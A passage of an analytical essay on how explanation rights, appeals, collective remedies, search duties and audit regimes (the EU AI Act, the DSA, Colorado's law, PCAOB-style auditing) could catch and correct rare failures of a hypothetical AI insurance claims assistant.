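It is unclear when this right starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but a few days before then, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, they postponed the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. But the article that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, and without it there may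 be no systems for Article 86 to cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the application date for the listed systems in general, and that is probably also when people can start to rely on Article 86.

### Credit notices and Colorado's replacement law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender either to state its specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender may not give only the reason that she failed to reach the required score. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so having an employee sign it does not exempt the lender.

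The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It requires lenders to name factors they actually considered, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders can therefore fill millions of notices from a short list of standard reasons. An equivalent notice from the insurer might give "type of damage" as the reason, which would be accurate but would not lead the claimant to the outdated policy.

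Colorado has gone further on paper. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is narrower but expressly covers decisions on insurance claims. If automated technology materially influences a refusal, the insurer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The claimant can then ask for the system's name and version, and for the kinds and sources of personal data used. They can also have wrong data corrected and request "meaningful human review".

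Review would help her more than the notice, because the notice would give the assistant's version and the sources of her data but not the policy text it had retrieved. The Colorado General Assembly defines meaningful review as review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Such a person would presumably see that the current policy covers burst pipes.

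But the insurer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the relevant factors: the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support its decision with specific evidence. An insurer that automated its claims department until few staff were left to read claims might still cite the shortage as a reason to refuse reviews.

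The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it immediately because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), published in late November, reports that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Consumers cannot sue under the law, so until then nobody could enforce the claimant's right.

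California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. In many cases they require businesses to offer either an alternative to the automated process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They do not apply to insurance, or to a business where someone who understands the output analyses it and has the power to change the decision.

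### Sending reasons to everyone

The EU's Digital Services Act relies less on people asking for an explanation. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons, with few exceptions. The statement gives the facts, the law or platform rule applied, whether the platform used automated means, and how to appeal. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and it may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body.

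All but small platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci counted 353 million entries from the eight largest social media platforms in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. A later study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from eight large platforms over the eight months around the 2024 European elections.

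Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million of the entries in *Automated Transparency* (2024) and concluded that the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X, which claimed to use no automated methods. Differences this large may reflect how the companies fill in the form as much as how they moderate content.

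The study of the election period found no significant change in how platforms moderated content around the vote. It could not establish whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database was too coarse to show their changes. The Commission has since revised the database's categories, which may make the platforms easier to compare.

Better categories would not reveal which decisions were wrong, because the entries do not include the removed posts. An outsider can count how often a platform cited its rule on hate speech, but cannot tell whether it removed a news report by mistake. The user knows what she posted, so even a standard statement may be enough for her to spot the mistake. The private copy is therefore more useful than the public one for correcting individual decisions, while the public copy is better for comparing platforms and catching contradictions in what they report.

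### The case for waiting until someone objects

Relying on the people affected can save a lot of work because they know things that the organisation doesn't. The claimant knows that her pipe burst and may have a copy of the current policy. Her complaint is also evidence of a failure, since complaints are far more likely than random interactions to involve one. Thirteen readers can handle all the complaints, while reading all 200,000 refusals would take about 2,400. People also tend to object when they have a lot to lose, so staff spend their time on cases that matter to someone.

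If the insurer triples its business and people complain at the same rate, the number of complaints to review still triples. The arrangement is affordable mainly because most refused claimants do nothing, and that could change. Fight Health Insurance, an online tool, already uses AI to draft appeals against refused health claims. If such tools led everyone to contest every refusal, the insurer would again need 2,400 readers, and only one in several hundred objections would be justified.

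At present, the more common problem is that few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than two in every 1,000 refused in-network claims in 2021. Insurers upheld 59% of the appealed refusals. Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans for older Americans. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

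People probably appeal their strongest cases, and a reversal may follow new documents rather than the discovery of a mistake, so these figures do not show that insurers wrongly refused four-fifths of all requests. But it is very unlikely that nearly all the mistakes were among the 11.7%. The assumption that one in ten people wronged by the claims assistant complains also seems optimistic given the marketplace figure. If only one in 100 did, the insurer would hear about ten of its 1,000 daily failures.

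Some people cannot appeal because they do not know there is anything to appeal. In Colorado, a company can give its advance notice of automated decisions through a prominent public posting, which many customers will never read. If a chatbot had wrongly told the woman that her policy excluded burst pipes, she might never have filed a claim, and then she would have had no refusal, notice or right to review. Colorado's law also exempts chatbots that only provide information, if their terms forbid using the answers in important decisions.

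People may also learn of a decision without learning how an institution made it. Pamuk describes the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students no evidence or grounds for the decisions and did not explain how it was using the AI tools. A student therefore cannot tell whether to dispute a post, a mistaken identity or the software's classification of a joke.

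Sending notices by default would reach more of these people at little cost, because the insurer already sends 200,000 refusal letters a day and software could add the clause, the policy version and appeal instructions. More people would then discover mistakes, although some would still be too ill, busy or intimidated to appeal.

### When winning changes nothing for anyone else

A successful appeal can also leave the cause of the mistake uncorrected. If the insurer pays the burst-pipe claim but doesn't update the outdated text, the assistant will wrongly refuse the next such claim. Explanations that tell people what to change can make this worse. Pamuk argues that they place responsibility for a bad outcome on the individual, and that people who follow the advice make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

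Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example, though it used conventional software, not AI. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily use them. The scheme continued until November 2019. According to the judge who approved a later class action settlement, the government had by then unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

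Class actions and other collective procedures are one response to this problem. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, and member states may allow them to do so without a request from anyone affected. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and, depending on national rules, to order compensation for everyone harmed. One organisation can then pay for lawyers and experts whom no single claimant could afford in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

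These procedures still depend on someone noticing a pattern. If a consumer organisation collects 20 refusal letters that all cite the 2025 policy to customers with 2026 policies, it has probably found the defect. If the letters all say "Your policy does not cover this type of damage", the organisation has little idea what connects the cases. Combining complaints, as the reporting schemes described earlier do, therefore works much better when the individual explanations are specific. Court action is also slow. The Robodebt settlement received final approval in 2021, four years after Carney's rulings.

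### A duty to search for similar cases

A faster remedy would be to require an organisation that confirms one error to look for others like it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, already imposes a similar duty. Firms must analyse the root causes of complaints and correct recurring problems, and its guidance tells them to consider compensating affected customers who have not complained. The explanation rights in the GDPR and Colorado's law, by contrast, are for the individual who uses them.

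Suppose the outdated text has been in the assistant's files for 60 days when the insurer upholds the burst-pipe complaint. As estimated earlier, the assistant uses that text in 10,000 interactions a day, and it causes a wrong outcome in about 400 of them. For simplicity, assume that all of these are refusals. The text has then caused 24,000 wrong refusals. If one in ten of these people complains, and the insurer corrects every justified complaint, it pays 2,400 people and leaves 21,600 unpaid. A search could reach the rest:

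1. Engineers replace the outdated text, so the number stops growing.
2. Staff use the index of all interactions to find the 600,000 in which the assistant used it.
3. Software reruns each one with both texts, as in the earlier test of a single day's interactions, at a cost of $12,000.
4. Staff read the 21,600 uncorrected refusals that the right policy would usually have turned into payments, which takes all 60 readers just over four days.
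5. The insurer pays these people and tells them what went wrong.

Finding and checking each extra case costs about 56 cents and takes about six minutes of reading. The insurer could avoid most of the reading by first checking 300 cases chosen at random from the group. If all 300 deserved payment, it could be 95% confident that more than 99% of the group did, and pay the rest without reviewing them.

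An insurer that kept full records for only 30 days could rerun just half of the 600,000 interactions. It would have to ask everyone else to resend their claim details, and many would not reply.

When the insurer searches for similar cases, it should look for claims that went wrong in the same way, even if they concern different damage. If it searched only for refused burst-pipe claims, it would miss people whose boiler claims the assistant wrongly refused because of the same old text, and it would waste time on burst-pipe claims that the assistant had judged under the right policy. It could also compare the policy version in every index entry with the version in force on the date of the damage, which might reveal other outdated texts that nobody has complained about.

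An insurer that confirms 100 errors a day can search for similar cases after each one if software does most of the testing. Once staff suspect a cause, software can test it on 1,000 interactions for $20, or $2,000 a day for all 100 errors. If staff instead read 1,000 similar cases for each error, they would have to read 100,000 a day, 20 times their capacity. If the suspected cause makes no difference in any of the 1,000 interactions tested, it probably affects fewer than 0.3% of such interactions, and the insurer can reasonably stop. Many of the errors will also share a cause, so one search will deal with several of them.

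Rerunning claims helps less when nobody knows what to change. If the assistant refused a claim because it considered a slow leak "gradual" damage, there is no outdated text to replace. People would have to read other claims about leaks and agree on what "gradual" means. A regulator could accept a smaller search in such cases if the insurer recorded how it chose the sample and what it found.

The duty also gives the insurer a new reason to deny mistakes. If the average wrongly refused claim is worth $3,000, admitting the error in the burst-pipe case could cost the insurer almost $65 million in payments to people who never complained. It would be much cheaper to pay the claimant as a gesture of goodwill and admit nothing. The duty should therefore begin whenever the insurer reverses a refusal without new facts from the claimant, whatever it calls the payment. A regulator would also need to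 check some of the complaints the insurer rejected, since the insurer could avoid the search by rejecting valid ones.

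## Duties to log, monitor and audit the whole system

The duty to search for similar cases begins only after the insurer has corrected one mistake. Other rules require a company to show, before anyone complains, that its procedures would prevent most failures and find many of the rest. These rules are partly modeled on financial auditing, in which a small team judges the accounts of a company that makes millions of transactions a year.

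### How accountants audit millions of transactions

Auditors of large American public companies give an opinion on the companies' internal controls as well as their accounts. A control is a procedure that prevents or detects errors, such as a rule that a second employee must approve every large payment. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, auditors check whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether they do.

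Suppose the insurer rewords 200 policies a year. One employee loads each new text into the assistant's files and removes the old one, and a second employee confirms the change. An auditor might find that nobody checks the backup copies, or that the second employee confirms changes without looking at them. She could also follow one burst-pipe claim from the form to the letter, which accountants call a walkthrough. The PCAOB ranks asking staff what they do as the weakest evidence, never enough by itself. It ranks repeating the check oneself as the strongest.

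Auditors usually test small samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms. Most firms wanted to be 90–95% confident that a control failed no more than 5–10% of the time. That requires testing 22 to 59 items and finding no failures.

An auditor would learn almost nothing about the claims assistant from a sample of 59 interactions. The sample would have a 0.6% chance of containing a failure, and a clean result would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, or 500,000 failures a day. A sample of 59 is much more informative about the 200 policy updates. The auditor would almost certainly notice if employees had left the old text in place 20 times, and would notice about half the time if they had done so twice.

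She should probably check all 200, since software can compare the dates. The best argument for auditing controls is that one outdated text causes about 400 wrong outcomes a day, as many as the staff would find in 800 days of reading random interactions.

The PCAOB requires financial auditors to test the figures directly, however good the controls appear. Auditors also may not conclude that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. An AI audit that examines only procedures therefore leaves out the direct testing that a financial audit requires.

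One of the accountants' shortcuts also suits AI badly. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control may not need to retest it the next year if she can verify that the program has not changed. The claims assistant changes often, and it can give different answers even when nobody has changed it. The PCAOB also warns that an automated calculation may depend on a separate file, such as a table of interest rates. The outdated policy text caused a fault of this kind. The policy changed but the model's files did not, so the unchanged model began to refuse valid claims.

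### Whose loss is material

Financial auditors only have to look for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent a material error or detect it in time. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. One refused kitchen claim is immaterial to a large insurer's accounts, even if the claimant loses her home because of it.

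*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, rejects relying solely on the rule of thumb that errors below 5% do not matter. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an unlawful transaction, and several small errors may be material together. Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount. By the same reasoning, the insurer could not excuse wrongly refusing claims by pointing to an equal number that it wrongly paid.

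The guidance is more lenient about insignificant errors that arise from the normal running of a system, which generally do not breach a company's duty to keep reasonably accurate books. But the SEC staff think that leaving an error that is cheap to correct is unlikely to be reasonable. The insurer can find and check each person harmed by the outdated text for about 56 cents and six minutes of reading, so it would have little excuse for leaving those errors uncorrected.

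Companies also have reasons to define materiality so that fewer errors count. In the statement *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, reports that his staff often hear arguments that a large error is immaterial. An insurer that could decide for itself which failures mattered would have the same incentive.

To protect claimants, auditors would have to ask what a reasonable claimant considers important. Suppose ten of the 1,000 failures in a day's 10 million cases are ruinous. That is one case in a million, or 3,650 people a year. Neither people nor machines could meet a rule that allowed no ruinous failures. If clerks decided the same cases and got 1% wrong, and the same share of their errors were ruinous, they would ruin 1,000 people a day.

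A more workable definition would be based on uncorrected failures. For example, the insurer would have a material weakness if there were a reasonable possibility that it would leave a ruinous failure, or a fault affecting more than 100 people, uncorrected for over 30 days. The PCAOB similarly judges a weakness by the errors it could allow, whether or not any have happened.

Accountants also tend to examine the largest items individually. If 3,000 of the insurer's daily refusals concerned more than $50,000 each, the staff could read all of them and the 1,100 complaints, and still have time for 900 random cases. They would miss some errors, and the threshold would not help a household that cannot afford to lose $5,000. The insurer usually does not know which households those are, so its definition of a large case would protect richer claimants better than poorer ones unless it also included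 complaints of hardship.

### What the EU AI Act would catch

The EU AI Act imposes several duties of this kind on high-risk systems. Household claims are not on its list, but the table shows what each duty would achieve if they were:

| Duty | Main requirement | Likely effect at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Staff can investigate the burst-pipe refusal if she complains in time |
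| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Trained people can understand, override and stop the system | Staff find one failure every two days in random cases, or about 93 a day in flagged ones |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Staff probably find the outdated text and the high failure rate for mobile homes |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Tell the authorities, normally within 15 days | The authorities may hear of a leaked medical history but not of a refused claim |

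The logging duty is limited. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), the logs have to cover events relevant to risks, major modifications, post-market monitoring and the system's operation, but the Act lists specific items only for some biometric systems. An insurer could therefore log the model version and the outcome but omit the policy text that the assistant retrieved. If it deleted its logs after six months, a claimant who complained in month 11 would find no log of her claim.

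Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. It does not require a person to read every outcome. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the Act does not clearly specify how much the people overseeing the system must understand. Sixty attentive readers might satisfy Article 14 even if they saw only one interaction in 2,000.

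Post-market monitoring is the most useful of the four duties for rare failures, because it concerns patterns. But the Act sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum sample, so its quality depends on the plan the provider writes. One of this year's amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may help. It lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where they strictly need it to find and correct certain biases. An insurer could then count failures among groups it could not otherwise identify.

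Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A leaked medical history would probably qualify, but a wrongly refused payment normally would not, even if one outdated text caused 400 such refusals a day. If the assistant leaked a medical history once in every 100 million interactions, there would be about 36 leaks a year, and the insurer would have to report only those it knew about.

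Outsiders will seldom check any of this in advance, because for most systems on the list the provider assesses its own compliance before selling or using the system. Verma and colleagues describe the role of notified bodies, independent organisations that examine documents and development procedures and may run tests. These bodies are required mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval. National authorities can demand documents and logs later, so they could look at individual interactions if they had a reason to.

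On the most natural reading, none of these duties applies yet to the systems on the list. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons compliance had become harder than expected.

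The dates for monitoring and incident reports, which Articles 72 and 73 cover, are less certain. The Omnibus did not postpone these articles, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk apply only later, a problem that also affects the right to an explanation in Article 86.

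### What compulsory audits have found

The Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to undergo yearly independent audits since 2023. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm, and must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and some contained negative conclusions.

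These auditors can look at individual moderation decisions, but their opinions concern the platform's duties. A sample of 59 removed posts could show whether users usually receive a statement of reasons, but would be far too small to show whether the platform wrongly removes one post in 1,000.

The audits' contribution to enforcement is also unclear. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. The audits may still have led platforms to correct problems that never reached the Commission.

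New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. It lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark. The auditor doesn't have to look at any individual application to compare these rates, and a rejected applicant learns nothing from them about her own case.

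For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

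New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department had received only two. This is very weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The Comptroller's auditors also checked 32 companies that the department had already reviewed, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one.

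### Newer rules and proposals

*Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by Matthew Arthurs in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state regulators. Under the guidance, examiners may ask an insurer for a list of its AI systems, its thresholds for acceptable performance, and records of its testing and audits. In March 2026, twelve states were trying out a new tool for collecting this information. The guidance calls for stricter controls where the possible harm to consumers is greater, so a claims assistant should attract more scrutiny than software that sorts letters.

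Banks have older and stricter rules for statistical models, including independent checks of a model and records of any problems. Federal regulators revised this guidance in 2026, and the new version, as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore have a mature process for auditing its credit scores but no equivalent federal guidance for a chatbot that handles loan applications. Other banking law still applies to the chatbot, but examiners have fewer standards to judge it by.

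The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor refused access to records could do little except resign or complain publicly.

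Financial auditors must respond more strongly when a company restricts their work. The PCAOB requires them to withdraw or state that they can give no opinion. Under a similar rule, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have described what they found in the one week of records that OpenAI let them review in depth, but could not have given an opinion on OpenAI's controls as a whole.

Other proposals concern who may audit and how thoroughly. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency. Such a registry could exclude dishonest auditors but would not give honest ones more access. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of assurance levels in 2026, described by Bodkin and colleagues, that runs from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors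 would spend months examining a company's systems and processes, and could interview staff about how the processes work in practice.

Embedded evaluators would have even better access because they would work inside the company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed them in September 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept them, the news agency ANI reported. Bodkin and colleagues also want embedded auditors to carry out their comprehension audits. An embedded evaluator at the insurer could open the burst-pipe file on the day of the complaint, before anyone replaced the outdated text. But she might come to share the views of the people she works with, so she should report to someone outside the company.

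The regimes differ most in what the examiner can see:

| Regime | Who examines | Access | Individual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most listed systems | The provider, then public authorities if they choose | Documents and logs | Only if an authority investigates |
| Digital Services Act | A firm that the platform pays | Relevant data and premises | Possibly in samples |
| New York hiring law | An independent auditor | Results by sex, race and ethnicity | Not required |
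| NAIC guidance | State insurance regulators | Records of systems, tests and audits | Possible, but the focus is on controls |
| US bank guidance | Bank staff and federal supervisors | Wide, for the models it covers | Generative and agentic AI excluded |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No enforceable right | No enforceable right |
| AAL-2 and above | Outside auditors | Systems, processes and staff for months | Possible |
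| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working in the company | Continuous, on agreed terms | Possible |

### Do these audits only certify paperwork?

Critics say that audits of procedures reward companies for keeping good records. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". A company may adopt procedures because an auditor can check them easily, whether or not they prevent errors. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for it, and its audits check whether management processes exist. The insurer could therefore perhaps earn a certificate without any outsider reading its claims.

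Fujitsu habitually recorded problems with Horizon as user error, which shows that a carefully followed procedure can hide mistakes. An auditor who checked only that every problem had a recorded cause would have been satisfied. To discover that the causes were wrong, she would have had to reinvestigate some of the problems.

People usually reply that nobody can examine enough individual outcomes at this volume. Arthurs imagines an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the number of reviewers stays the same. The reviewers check 10% of the decisions at first, then perhaps 5%. He argues that the insurer should stop treating a sample as a system of control. Instead, it should decide which decisions AI may make, record how often people override them, and review more cases after a model changes or complaints rise.

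Arthurs's recommendations are sensible, but his example does not show that sampling has become weaker. Reviews rise from 100 to 250 a week, so the sample measures the failure rate better, even though each customer is less likely to be reviewed. He also sells books about the method he recommends and offers no evidence that companies using it make fewer mistakes.

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) combine both kinds of audit in an example. They imagine an insurer whose AI sets premiums, and customers in some areas who complain that theirs are too high. An auditor uses the complaints to design test applications, confirms the pattern, then gets access to the system and traces the problem to old data. She proposes new controls and checks them in later audits. Neither the tests nor the procedures alone would have revealed both the harm and its cause.

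The problem in this example is relatively easy for the auditor to find, because high premiums affect whole districts and customers can see them. A few hundred test applications would probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. The auditor who designs the new controls also probably should not judge them later, since she would be auditing her own work. A second firm could do one of the two jobs.

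The critics are therefore right about audits that only review documents, and the reply justifies only audits that test whether controls work. An auditor can run such a test by planting errors. If she gives the insurer 100 claims with the wrong policy text and its checks catch 20, she learns that they missed 80, which the written procedures would not have shown.

### Three designs for the claims assistant

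An audit of procedures would be the cheapest design and could prevent the most failures. By checking all 200 policy updates, the auditor would find the outdated text and stop 400 failures a day. The other 600 would continue, and she could not tell whether the insurer's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 was true.

Outside auditors could test that claim by reading a random sample of interactions. Suppose they read 30,000 over a year, as many as the insurer's staff read in six days. If they find three failures, the expected number, they can be 95% confident that the rate was below about 2.6 in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would find about 30. The auditors should draw the cases from live records, because a company can prepare for a test. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

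With sampling, the insurer would have to publish a failure rate that the auditors had measured. The auditors could also report each failure they found to the insurer, which could then search for similar ones. Sampling would help almost nobody directly, because the auditors would find only three of the 365,000 failures the assistant produces each year.

The third design would limit the number of interactions to what the insurer's staff can review. None of the regimes described above does this, but American medicine has a similar rule. A laboratory worker who examines cervical smears for signs of cancer may read at most 100 slides a day, so a laboratory has to employ more readers to process more slides. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that seemed normal.

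For the insurer, everything depends on what the staff have to read:

| Staff must read every | Cases per 10 million interactions | Daily limit with 5,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 10 million | 5,000 |
| Flag, with a 0.5% false-alarm rate | about 51,000 | about 980,000 |
| Flag, with a 0.05% false-alarm rate | about 5,950 | about 8.4 million |
| Complaint | 1,100 | about 45 million |

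The first limit would shut the service down. Under the second, the assistant would fail about 98 times a day and staff would see 93 of the failures, so nearly everyone it wronged could get a correction. But somebody would have to handle the other 9 million interactions. If clerks handled them and got 1% wrong, they would cause about 90,000 failures a day, whereas the assistant would cause about 900 on the same interactions. A strict limit could therefore leave far more people wronged, unless the clerks' mistakes were much easier to correct.

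A limit based on complaints is easier to defend. It would not restrict the insurer's present business, but it would require more staff if complaints grew faster than the number of readers. For example, if people complained about correct outcomes once in 1,000 interactions, the limit would fall to about 5 million interactions a day. The insurer would then have to double its staff, handle fewer interactions, or explain its decisions well enough to prevent unjustified complaints.

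The insurer could also evade such a limit. It could hide the complaint form, or claim a very large review capacity by approving files in 1.2 seconds each. If the limit depended on flags, the insurer could choose a reviewer that flagged fewer files. A regulator would have to set a minimum reading time, plant errors to measure what reviewers miss, and check that customers can find the form.

The volume limit would not help the 900 people a day whom the assistant wrongs and who never complain, so it makes sense only alongside the other two designs. The audit of procedures should come first, because it removes causes of failure whether or not anyone complains. Outside sampling would then show roughly how many failures remain. If the rate were much higher than the insurer had claimed, the regulator could lower the volume limit until the insurer found out why.
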